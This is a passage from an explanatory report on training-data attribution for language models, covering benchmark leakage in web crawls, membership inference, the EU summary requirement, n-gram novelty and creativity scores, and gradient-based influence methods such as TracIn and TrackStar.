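| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.2% | May 2025 crawl | 0.7% |
| MGSM (questions taken from GSM8K) | 72.8% | May 2025 crawl | 0.8% |
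| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 40.1% | DCLM-baseline | 1.5% |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 40.0% | April and May 2025 crawls | 3.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 34.1% | DCLM-baseline | 3.1% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 30.2% | February 2025 crawl | 12.2% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 28.4% | DCLM-baseline | 9.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.6% | February to April 2025 crawls | 0.0% |
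| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.0% | – | 0.0% |

A leaked question does more damage if the answer is next to it. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, classify the dirty questions from three of the corpora. For each question, they gave the model the rarest matching piece with 400 characters on either side.

| What the corpus contains | Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
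|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer, both as in the test | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| Question, with the answer worded differently | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

The correct answer therefore appeared near the question in 64% to 85% of cases. The true share may be higher, since GPT-4o mini could not have seen an answer key at the bottom of a long page.

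These figures do not cover the May 2025 crawl, the source of the 74.2% for GSM8K. Xu and colleagues traced most of the GSM8K matches to a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The dataset's makers had copied the questions and put mistakes into the solutions and final answers to test whether models can spot errors. The same dataset probably caused the jump in May. If so, the 74.2%, the most alarming number in the study, mostly reflects questions that appear with wrong answers. The 40.1% for SQuAD and 34.1% for ARC-Challenge are more worrying, because the matching questions in DCLM-baseline usually came with the right answer.

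Test questions also leak through ordinary publishing. The AIME problems were on a website that publishes the exams, and a blog post quoted one question from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, as a sample.

### From a web crawl to a particular model

None of this shows that a given model trained on the questions. Developers choose which crawl releases to use, discard many of the pages and often filter out known test questions. The shares also vary widely by month. SQuAD's was 33.0% in February 2025 and 1.5% in April, while GSM8K's went from 0.7% in April to 74.2% in May and 7.3% in June. Two developers who used neighbouring releases could therefore have ended up with very different data, and a model that finished training before May 2025 can't have learned from that month's crawl. Finding no test questions in a crawl doesn't show that a model never trained on them either, because its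 developer may have obtained them elsewhere.

DCLM-baseline is closer to real training data, because its makers filtered it for that purpose. It makes up most of OLMo 2's pretraining corpus, so the results for it largely apply to that model. For a model with unpublished data, they show only that the questions were easy to pick up by accident. Xu and colleagues say that benchmark scores may overestimate models' abilities. That is a fair warning, but they did not measure any model's score with and without the leaked questions.

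### Guessing from the model's behaviour

Researchers without access to a model's training data have tried to infer from its predictions whether it trained on a text. Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, so these methods, called membership inference tests, treat a text with unusually low loss as more likely to be a "member" of the training data. But some texts are easier to predict than others whether or not the model trained on them, and researchers evaluating the tests often had to guess which texts were members.

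Nik Khah replaced the guesses with infini-gram counts. The study used two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, whose pretraining corpora are public and indexed. It used the sentences from the six novels, plus twelve famous lines from sources such as *Hamlet* and the Gettysburg Address. To make a non-member, Nik Khah usually replaced one word of a sentence with a near-synonym, such as "house" with "cottage", and kept the result only if infini-gram didn't find it in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus.

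The first experiment measured how well loss separates members from non-members in OLMo 2 1B, a model with a billion parameters. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen member has a lower loss than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect test would score 1.

| Members | Non-members | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences, 1–9 copies | Mostly one-word edits | 0.66 |
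| Ordinary sentences, 10–99 copies | Mostly one-word edits | 0.59 |
| Ordinary sentences, 100–999 copies | Mostly one-word edits | 0.57 |
| Famous lines, median 1,192 copies | One-word edits | 0.83 |
| The same famous lines | Newly written modern sentences | 0.94 |

If the test detected exposure, the score should rise with the number of copies. Among ordinary sentences it doesn't, and the differences between the three groups are within the margin of error. The twelve famous lines score much higher, but their score depends on which non-members they are compared with. It rises from 0.83 to 0.94 between the last two rows, where only the non-members differ.

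Thirteen of the 115 non-members used for the ordinary sentences may well have been in the corpus with different punctuation. They were sentences from the novels that infini-gram had failed to find, and the model typically had a lower loss on them than on the members. Excluding them raises every score for ordinary sentences by about 0.03 and leaves the pattern unchanged.

The second experiment avoided comparing different sentences. It gave the same sentence s to an OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model of similar size, and compared the difference in loss with the difference in exposure:

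$$\Delta_{\text{loss}}(s)=\text{loss}_{\text{OLMo}}(s)-\text{loss}_{\text{Pythia}}(s),$$

$$\Delta_{\text{copies}}(s)=\ln(1+n_{\text{OLMo}}(s))-\ln(1+n_{\text{Pythia}}(s)).$$

Here n is the number of copies in each family's corpus. One sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about 100 times in OLMo 2's corpus and 10 times in Pythia's, so its difference in exposure is about 2.2. A sentence from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared 5 and 14 times, which gives about −0.9. If exposure lowers loss, OLMo 2 should do better relative to Pythia on the *Moby Dick* sentence than on the Sherlock Holmes one.

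However, it might do so for another reason, such as having trained on more prose in Melville's style. Nik Khah therefore compared sentences only with others from the same novel. Across 747 sentences, the rank correlation between the number of copies and the loss was −0.084 for the models with about 7 billion parameters and −0.065 for those with 12 or 13 billion. A value of −1 would mean that more copies always went with lower loss, and 0 would mean no relation. The first result is statistically significant and the second narrowly isn't. In both cases, the number of copies accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

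Comparing a sentence with a one-word edit of it can also mislead. The original had a lower loss than its edited version in more than 90% of pairs, and its tokens were on average about 1.5 times as probable, so a test based on this comparison would look excellent. For ordinary sentences, however, the gap was about the same, within the margin of error, whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times. The gap probably arises because the author's word fits the sentence better than the substitute.

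Nik Khah concludes that loss can't provide clean evidence of membership for these models and texts. Exposure to up to roughly a thousand copies of a sentence has only a faint effect on loss. Sentences with more copies are famous and appear many times in both corpora, so the effect of exposure can't be separated from whatever else makes a famous line easy to predict.

The case against the tests is strong for ordinary sentences and weaker for famous ones. Infini-gram's counts miss copies with different formatting, and such errors tend to push a correlation towards zero, so the true effect of exposure may be somewhat larger than the measured one. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, and Nik Khah ran it at reduced numerical precision. For the famous lines, the gap between original and edit grew with model size, from 0.55 to 0.79 to 0.93 nats per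 token (a nat is a logarithmic unit of probability). Fame can't easily explain that growth, because all three models were tested on the same twelve lines. Larger models may therefore show a clearer trace of exposure, though twelve sentences are too few to establish this.

### Models whose data is secret

For a closed model, neither kind of test gives a firm answer. If a passage appears thousands of times on the public web, a model trained on web text has very probably trained on some copy of it. A match on a single obscure page is weak evidence, since the developer may have skipped or filtered out that page. A failed search is even weaker evidence that the text was absent, because companies may also train on licensed books, private data and conversations with users.

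Only a few developers, such as Ai2 and the teams behind Marin and Apertus, publish their full training data, and even published data is not always searchable. Infini-gram's manual lists indexes for the training data of OLMo 2, OLMoE and Pythia, but none for Marin or Apertus.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, even those that keep their data secret, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's template asks them to name large public datasets and list the web domains from which they collected the most text, generally the top 10%. They do not have to publish the text or list individual works. The novelist could learn from a summary that a developer collected text from a site that hosts her book, but not whether the book was in the corpus.

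The duty has applied since August 2025, and the EU gained the power to enforce it a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Enforcement may make the summaries more reliable, but even a complete and accurate summary would be too coarse to replace a search.

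### The risk of exposing private and copyrighted text

A public index makes it easier to find text that people would rather keep hidden. Anyone can search for a person's name and read what follows it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could expose copyrighted material, personal information and toxic text in the training data. OLMoTrace shows short excerpts, but the programming interfaces for infini-gram and infini-gram mini can return longer passages. Infini-gram can return up to 10,000 tokens of a document in a single request, which is longer than most news articles, and infini-gram mini can return up to 10,000 characters on either side of a match.

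If a site owner deletes a page, the copy in the corpus stays searchable until someone also removes it from the index. This weakens one possible defense of open search, that the pages came from the public web, where ordinary search engines already find them.

People can object to the use of their data only if they can find out about it. Search gives authors and private individuals a way to check, and Ruckdeschel and colleagues argue that it could benefit creators whose work is in the corpus. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could use it to find and remove sensitive documents before training. Hiding the index would not remove a phone number from a model that has already memorised it. Operators can also limit the harm from search by showing shorter excerpts or hiding contact details, though shorter excerpts would make matches harder to judge in context.

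Open search also creates a legal risk for the projects that offer it, because a publisher can search the corpus for its articles and sue. The publisher would have much less evidence against a company that keeps its data secret. Ruckdeschel and colleagues worry that lawsuits aimed at commercial services could affect non-commercial projects instead, and they see a need for clear legal protection.

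## How much of what a model writes appears word for word in its training data?

The share of a model's text that appears in its training data depends on the length of the sequences being matched. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, compared text from Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, with its training corpus, the Pile. About 92% of the model's two-token sequences appeared in the Pile, but only 7% of its ten-token sequences did. For text that people wrote after the Pile was collected, the figures were 95% and 2%. The model repeated long sequences more often than people did, but because human text also matches, a model's match rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for human text.

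### Effective n and the human baseline

Infini-gram's language model, which predicts each token from the longest matching ending, or suffix, of the text before it, provides a measure that doesn't require choosing a length in advance. For a token wᵢ and a corpus D, the model's formula is:

$$P_\infty(w_i\mid w_{1:i-1})=\frac{\mathrm{cnt}(w_{i-(n-1):i-1}\,w_i\mid D)}{\mathrm{cnt}(w_{i-(n-1):i-1}\mid D)},$$

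$$n=\max\{n'\in[1,i] : \mathrm{cnt}(w_{i-(n'-1):i-1}\mid D)>0\}.$$

Here cnt is the number of occurrences, and n is the "effective n", the length of the longest matching suffix plus one for the token to be predicted. In the earlier example, the longest matching suffix of the prompt "bab" was "ab", so the effective n is 3.

Liu and colleagues measured effective n on human writing from the Pile's validation set, which the Pile's makers had set aside for testing. They took 50 documents from each type of source and cut each document to 1,024 tokens. They removed training documents that overlapped heavily with this set, which left a corpus of 360 billion tokens. The mean effective n was 9.1. The median was 7, so at a typical point in a document, the last six tokens also appeared in the corpus in the same order.

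The infini-gram model gave the actual next token a probability above one half for 47% of tokens, compared with 29% for a conventional model limited to five-token sequences. Infini-gram's figure rose above 75% when the effective n was 16 or more. The model was good at completing long words, set phrases such as "born in" and names such as "Trinity College", all of which writers repeat without copying anyone.

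### Matches expected by chance

A simple calculation shows why human text matches at these lengths. Suppose each token of a phrase carries h bits of information on average, so that a reader who knows the preceding words would guess it with a probability of about 2⁻ʰ. A phrase of n tokens then has a probability of 2⁻ʰⁿ, and the expected number of copies in a corpus of N tokens is

$$E=N\cdot 2^{-hn}, \qquad\text{which equals 1 when}\qquad n=\frac{\log_2 N}{h}.$$

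*Non-parametric change-point detection using string matching algorithms* (2011) gives the same expression for the typical length of a match. The expression rests on a theorem by Ornstein and Weiss, which appears in *On Match Lengths and the Asymptotic Behavior of Sliding Window Lempel-Ziv Algorithm* (2013) and applies to sources whose statistical properties stay the same over time.

The values of h in the table below are assumed, for illustration only. The two corpus sizes are those of the decontaminated Pile and the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct.

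| Kind of phrase | Bits per token | Copies of a 10-token phrase in 360 billion tokens | Copies in 4.6 trillion tokens | Length with one expected copy in 4.6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrasing | 2 | 343,000 | 4.4 million | 21 tokens |
| Ordinary prose | 4 | 0.3 | 4 | 10.5 tokens |
| Rare names and terms | 8 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 5.3 tokens |

Corpus size has a modest effect on the length of chance matches. OLMo's corpus is about 13 times as large as the decontaminated Pile, so it should contain 13 times as many chance copies of any given phrase. But the length at which one copy is expected grows by less than one token for ordinary prose.

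**Span length** matters far more, because each extra token of ordinary prose divides the expected number of copies by 16.

**Word rarity** can matter even more. A word that makes up one in a million tokens carries about 20 bits when the context gives no hint of it. Replacing a 4-bit token with that word divides the expected number of copies by about 65,000. OLMoTrace favors spans of rare tokens for this reason, but it multiplies the tokens' frequencies as if the words were independent, which makes stock phrases look much rarer than they are. In the lighthouse example, "It is one of the most popular" had a unigram probability of 10⁻¹⁸. At that probability, we would expect only 0.000005 copies of this everyday phrase in 4.6 trillion tokens.

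Long chance matches are also more likely when a tool searches a whole response than when it checks a single phrase. A 450-token response has about 450 places where a match could start, and the tool reports the longest matches it finds among them. At 4 bits per token, we would expect one chance match somewhere in the response at a length of log₂(450 × 4.6 × 10¹²)/4, or about 12.7 tokens, compared with 10.5 for a single phrase chosen in advance.

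Real text shares longer passages with the corpus than the formula predicts, because people quote, copy and fill in templates. A sample of comparable human writing is therefore a better baseline than the formula, provided the sample isn't in the corpus.

### Models compared with people

Merrill and colleagues define a text's "n-novelty" as the share of its n-grams that don't occur in the training corpus. In their example, each letter is a token and the corpus has two documents, "hello" and "world". The string "lloyd" has four 2-grams, of which "oy" and "yd" are new, so its 2-novelty is 2/4. Its 3-novelty is 2/3, because only "llo" occurs in the corpus. They also record the length of the longest matching suffix at each position, which is one less than effective n. For "lloyd" these lengths are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1, an average of 1.4.

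Merrill and colleagues generated 500 texts of 1,000 tokens from each of eight Pythia models. They first used the Pile's validation set as a baseline, but a quarter of its documents shared a sequence of 50 tokens with the training data, and 2.4% matched it in full over 1,000 tokens. Chance could hardly explain this overlap, because they had calculated that nearly all sequences of 23 or more tokens should be new, assuming that 90% of tokens carry at least 1.8 bits of information. They therefore added a second baseline of Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the Pile's cutoff.

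| Text | Mean length of longest matching suffix (tokens) | Longest match (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| People: Pile validation set | 29.9 | 1,000 |
| People: later Reddit posts and papers | 4.7 | 66 |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 4.2 | 187 |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 6.2 | 376 |
| The same model at temperature 0.5 | 14.2 | 983 |

The two human baselines differ from each other much more than the largest model differs from the later human text. The mean of 9.1 that Liu and colleagues found corresponds to a suffix of 8.1 tokens, and by that baseline Pythia-12B would look less repetitive than people. The studies split text into tokens differently and used different kinds of writing, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, whether a model repeats more than people do clearly depends on whose writing it is compared with and how well the researchers cleaned the corpus.

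Many of Pythia-12B's longest matches were boilerplate. One was a 64-token piece of a software licence with 45,000 copies in the Pile, and another was a list of Linux code libraries with 213,000. Such matches show that the model learned a standard text, but they don't identify a particular source document.

Both studies found more matches in the output of larger models and when models chose words less randomly. Liu and colleagues gave the models the first 50 tokens of human documents and had them write the rest. With greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token, Llama-2 70B's text had longer matches than human text did. Its text came closest to human text with nucleus sampling, which picks at random from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. For Pythia-12B, lowering the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, from 1 to 0.5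 cut the share of ten-token sequences that were new from 93% to 71%. Merrill and colleagues suggest this happens because Pythia gives extra probability to tokens that complete a sequence from its training data, and less random methods discard the alternatives.

These were base models from 2023 or earlier. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested 2024 chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google on ordinary requests, such as writing a tutorial or a travel blog. The developers keep their training data secret, so the team searched 10 terabytes of web text. On average, 7% to 15% of a model's output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word in that text. About 2.5% of responses contained a match of 100 characters, and 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Explanatory writing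 had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing.

The median overlap was zero for people given similar tasks, but the mean for human film reviews exceeded 7% because some reviewers had plagiarised. Of the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 122 were copies of other reviews. Human text used as a baseline can therefore include copied text.

A 50-character match can be a common phrase or a distinctive one. Aerni and colleagues found both the stock phrase "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse" and a fragment about microwave frequencies that appears on only a handful of web pages. To separate memorised text from common phrases, they asked models to write news articles about events from before and after each model's training cutoff. Overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Memorisation probably explains much of the difference, but the web text they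 searched for matches ended in March 2022, so it also lacked names and phrases specific to later events.

In the more recent *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), researchers gave GPT models the titles and abstracts of published papers and had them write the rest. They compared each result with two documents instead of comparing two groups of prompts. They counted the 8- and 13-word sequences it shared with the original paper, excluding those from the abstract, then repeated the count with a different paper from the same collection. The second count estimates how much overlap the field's conventions produce alone.

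### The Creativity Index

The best-known attempt to turn such matches into a score for originality is the Creativity Index. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, define the "L-uniqueness" of a text x as the share of its words that lie in no matching sequence of L or more words:

$$\mathrm{uniq}(x,L)=\frac{\text{words of } x \text{ outside every match of length} \ge L}{\text{all words of } x}.$$

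The index is the sum of this share over a range of minimum match lengths. When the 24-token lighthouse reply is compared with its invented corpus, matches of five or more tokens leave 3 tokens uncovered, matches of six or more leave 10, and matches of seven or more also leave 10. The reply's index for lengths 5 to 7 is therefore 3/24 + 10/24 + 10/24, or about 0.96.

Lu and colleagues gave five models the opening sentences of novels, poems and speeches and compared the models' continuations with professional human writing, using the RedPajama corpus as the reference. For older human texts, they excluded documents that copied or quoted the text so that it would not match itself. The human index was 52.2% higher than the models' for novels, 31.1% higher for poems and 115.3% higher for speeches, an average of 66.2%. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference.

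Also counting near-verbatim matches, in which the words differ but have similar meanings, widened the gap for novels to 102.5%. The models' matches were also concentrated in fewer documents. On average, 13 documents were enough to cover half of a model's text, compared with 41 for a human text.

The gap between human and machine writing is large, but human books also differ widely from one another. *The Hunger Games* scored 35.4% higher than *Twilight*, a bigger gap than between human and machine poems. The index is also inflated for models that trained on text outside RedPajama. For GPT-4, the team therefore replaced the web corpus with text written by three other models, and people scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4. GPT-4's writing thus resembles other models' text more than human writing does, but this comparison doesn't measure how much GPT-4 repeats its training data.

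Lu and colleagues also reported that post-training with human feedback lowers the index by 30.1% on average. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite when they checked OLMo-7B's output against its training data. After post-training, the share of unseen 5-grams rose from 37% to 42% for stories, from 41% to 71% for lines of poetry and from 52% to 56% for practical problems. They suggest that the choice of corpus explains the disagreement. Matches with the web at large show how conventional a text is, while matches with the model's own corpus come closer to measuring repetition. However, they tested only one pair of models, and the two studies also used different tasks.

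Only 36% of the 5-grams in the dataset's own lines of poetry were unseen, half the share for the post-trained model. If some of those lines were in the training corpus, their presence would have lowered this figure. Padmakumar and colleagues still concluded that the models' writing was generally less novel than the human references, because their measure of novelty combines unseen n-grams with quality, and the models usually scored lower on quality.

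### Whether people find unmatched wording original

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 8,618 ratings from 26 professional writers, who judged expressions in *New Yorker* fiction and in passages by OLMo models. An expression counted as creative if a writer found that it was original, made sense on its own and fit its context. The team used infini-gram's probabilities, calculated from the models' training data, to measure how unexpected each expression was.

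An increase of one standard deviation in this measure roughly doubled the odds that a writer judged an expression creative. About 91% of the ratings for the most unexpected quarter of expressions were not "creative", but this is partly because only 7% of all ratings called an expression original. A quarter of the creative expressions, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", were less unexpected than average, which is better evidence of the measure's limits.

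In text from the OLMo models, but not in human text, more unexpected wording was less likely to fit its context. A model can evidently avoid matches by using wording that doesn't fit. In a smaller test with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the odds that a writer found an expression creative were about half those for human text. The test used five passages from each model, and the team had no access to either model's training data.

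Single rare words may account for part of the novelty readers perceive. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.63 between a word's rarity in Pythia's pretraining data and human ratings of metaphor novelty. The correlation was only 0.46 for the predictions of a small Pythia model after 15 billion tokens of training.

Matching also measures wording better than ideas. *GENIE* (2026) paraphrased machine-written stories and, separately, changed their plots. Paraphrasing raised the Creativity Index by 1.29 standard deviations, while changing the plots raised it by only 0.93. The paper calculated the index against other machine-written stories instead of the web, but the same weakness would apply to comparisons with the web, since any rewording breaks verbatim matches. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reports that texts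 with original solutions or research ideas don't necessarily contain many unique n-grams. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with a set of measures that included the index, and found that novelty scores often had weak or negative correlations with scores for quality and diversity.

Saakyan and colleagues tested the index on pairs of passages, one by a trained writer and one by a model, both imitating a famous author. Experts tended to prefer the passage with the higher index. They also tended to prefer the passage in which GPT-5 identified more original expressions, and the index added no significant information about their preferences beyond that count.

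## How do gradient-based methods estimate a training document's influence?

Unlike text search, gradient-based methods use the model's parameters. They estimate how training on a document would change those parameters, and whether the change would make a particular output more or less probable.

### The effect of one training step

A model's loss on a text rises as the model gives that text less probability. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A training step lowers the loss by moving every parameter a short distance in the opposite direction. If θ stands for the parameters, z for a training document, L for the loss and η for the step size, the new parameters are

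$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

Let q be the query, the prompt together with the output that someone wants to trace. For a small step, the change in the query's loss is roughly the distance each parameter moved times the query's own slope for that parameter, added up over all parameters:

$$L(q,\theta')-L(q,\theta)\approx\nabla L(q,\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta)=-\eta\,\nabla L(q,\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

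The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and summing the results. If the sum is positive, training on z also lowers the loss on q, so the output becomes more probable. If it is negative, the output becomes less probable.

TracIn, a method from Google, adds up these effects over the whole of training. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, begin with an ideal version that records how far the query's loss falls at every step that uses the document. The scores of all training documents then add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss. But this would require knowing the query before training starts. The practical version uses checkpoints, copies of the parameters that developers save along the way:

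$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_i \eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_i).$$

A gradient can be computed for any text, including text the model never trained on. Garima and colleagues interpret the score of such a text as an estimate of the influence it would have had if it had been in the training data. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model trained on a text, which has to be established separately.

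### The effect of removing a document

Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s, estimate something slightly different: how the finished model would change if one document had been missing. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to modern machine learning. For a model trained on n documents, their formula is

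$$\mathcal I(z,q)=-\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),\qquad H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla^2L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

Here θ̂ denotes the trained parameters, and 𝓘(z,q) is the rate at which the query's loss changes as z gets slightly more weight in training. Removing z reduces its weight by 1/n, so the predicted change in loss is −𝓘(z,q)/n.

The formula has the same two gradients as TracIn, with the inverse of the Hessian, H, between them. The Hessian describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters move. Removing one document barely shifts the parameters in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving them would quickly raise the loss on the other documents, but it can shift them much further where the loss is nearly flat. The inverse Hessian accounts for this by shrinking effects in sharply curved directions and enlarging them in flat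 ones.

A hypothetical model with two parameters, a and b, illustrates the difference. It is trained on 100 documents, each with a target value. The loss on 80 of them depends only on a, and the loss on the other 20 depends only on b. Each document's loss is half the squared distance between its target value and the parameter it depends on, so training sets each parameter to the average of the target values in its group.

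Document A is in the group of 80, and its value is 2 above the average. Document B is in the group of 20, and its value is 1 above the average. The query's loss is half the squared distance between a + b and a target 1 above the current sum, so it equals 0.5. The gradients are (−2, 0) for A, (0, −1) for B and (−1, −1) for the query.

Since 80% of the documents constrain a and 20% constrain b, the Hessian has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its inverse has 1.25 and 5. The influence of A is −(−1 × 1.25 × −2) = −2.5, and the influence of B is −(−1 × 5 × −1) = −5. Dividing by 100 and reversing the sign gives the predicted effect of removal. The model is simple enough to work out the true effects as well:

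| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Product with the query's gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Predicted fall in the query's loss after one step of size 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Actual fall | 0.180 | 0.095 |
| Predicted rise in the query's loss if the document is removed | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| Actual rise after retraining | 0.026 | 0.054 |

A matters twice as much as B by the first measure and half as much by the second. Both results are correct, because the first measures the effect of an extra training step on a document and the second measures the effect of removing it. An extra step on A lowers the query's loss more than one on B, but if A were missing, 79 other documents would still keep *a* close to its old value, while only 19 would do the same for *b*.

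### Where the approximations fail

Both formulas are first-order approximations, which treat the loss on the query as a straight line near the current parameters, so they work best for small changes. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that the estimate can be inaccurate when a group of documents is removed, because the parameters may then move a long way. In the invented model, suppose ten of the 20 documents that depend on b have the same value as B and the other ten lie 1 below the average. The individual predictions for removing the first ten add up to a 0.5 increase in the query's loss, but retraining without those ten raises it by 1.5.

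Duplicates cause a related problem because removing one of many copies barely changes the model, even when the copies together matter a great deal. Garima and colleagues regard this as a weakness of defining influence by removal. TracIn instead credits each copy for the training steps that used it.

Influence functions also assume that training has reached the lowest possible loss, and that the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Large language models satisfy neither assumption. Koh and Liang used small image classifiers to test how much this matters. For a simple model of handwritten digits, they took the 500 training images with the largest predicted effect on one test image and retrained without each in turn. The predictions closely matched the actual changes. They then took a small neural network that had not finished training and continued training it without each of the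 100 most influential images. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86.

That is a good result under difficult conditions, but the network had 2,616 parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter language model has about three million times as many. In another of their experiments, some of the images that most helped a network recognise a fish were photographs of dogs, which shows that an influential example need not resemble the query.

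Garima and colleagues tested the straight-line approximation on a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters. The predicted changes in loss after individual training steps had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes. The choice of checkpoint was a bigger problem. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than the last one did, because gradients become very small once a model has learned its examples. Different checkpoints also contain different information, since a model learns different things at different times, but methods for large language models usually use only one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, likewise warns that relying on selected checkpoints may make TracIn less accurate.

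### TrackStar, step by step

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store or invert. TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, replaces the Hessian with corrections that take less computation, and compresses the gradients enough to store one for every training example.

TrackStar was applied to an 8-billion-parameter model trained for two passes over the English part of C4. It compared each query with all 365 million examples in the corpus, which total 160 billion tokens. Earlier gradient-based studies of models with billions of parameters had searched only a small part of the pretraining data, for fewer than 100 outputs.

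The method turns each training example, and each query, into a vector:

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt V},\qquad \mathrm{score}(z,q)=\frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}.$$

1. The program computes the loss gradient for all parameters except those of the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. For a training example, every token contributes. For a query such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA", only the answer does.
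2. It divides each number in the gradient by √V, the typical size of that parameter's gradient. Otherwise, a few parameters with habitually large gradients would dominate the product. The optimiser, the algorithm that sets the size of each parameter's training steps, already keeps these estimates, so the correction costs little.
3. It compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection, P. Each new number is a randomly weighted sum of old ones, and the product of two compressed gradients stays close to the product of the originals. One table of random weights for the whole gradient would need about 5 × 10¹⁴ entries. Chang and colleagues instead arrange the gradient in 16 large tables and multiply each by a small random table on either side, which shrinks it to 64 rows and 64 columns.
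4. It applies R, a stand-in for the Hessian that records how the compressed gradients vary together. This reduces the weight of directions in which many examples have large gradients. R also includes the gradients of the queries, so that wording they share, such as "is located in the following country", counts for less.
5. It scales every vector to length 1. The score is then a cosine similarity between −1 and 1.

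Chang and colleagues used a tail-patch test to measure what steps 4 and 5 contribute. For each query, they gave the finished model one extra training step on each of the ten highest-ranked examples separately, and averaged the resulting changes in the probability of the correct answer. The average change was +0.04% without steps 4 and 5, +1.95% with step 5 alone and +2.11% with both. The result with both steps was well above that for BM25.

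Scaling gradients to length 1 helps so much because long documents collect large gradients over their many tokens and would otherwise rank highly for unrelated queries. But it also discards the gradients' magnitudes. In the invented model, A and B would tie if their gradients were scaled this way without a Hessian correction, even though a step on A has twice the effect. A TrackStar score can therefore rank documents, but it doesn't predict how much the loss would change.

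TrackStar's top-ranked examples stated the fact being traced less often for very common facts than for moderately common ones. This may be because TrackStar uses only the final checkpoint. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned the very common facts early, leaving little gradient for them by the end of training.

### What an index of gradients costs

TrackStar's compressed gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes, or about 240,000 bytes per example. That is about 540 bytes per token, nearly 80 times infini-gram's 7. The other TrackStar sizes in the table below are estimates based on these averages. For OLMo's corpus, the lower estimate assumes one vector per document, and the higher one assumes that long documents are split into passages of the same average length as C4's.

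| | Infini-gram | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Storage per token | 7 bytes | About 540 bytes |
| Index of C4's 160 billion tokens | About 1.1 terabytes | 87 terabytes |
| Index of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct's 4.6 trillion tokens | About 32 terabytes | 750 to 2,500 terabytes |
| Main work in building it | Sorting text | Computing a gradient for every example |
| Data needed per query | About 80 small reads per shard | Every stored vector |
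| Models it can serve | Any model trained on the corpus | One model at one checkpoint |

Computing a gradient takes about as much work as training on the same text. The model went through C4 twice in training, so by a rough estimate, building the index took half as much computing as training did. Searching the index means reading 87 terabytes, which would take about a day from a disk that delivers one gigabyte per second. The work therefore has to be spread over many machines, and processing many queries together is more efficient.

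The last row of the table may matter most in practice. One infini-gram index of OLMo 2's pretraining data serves both the 13-billion and 32-billion-parameter models. A gradient index built for one model would be useless for the other, and it would go out of date if that model were trained further.

### Training on the output instead

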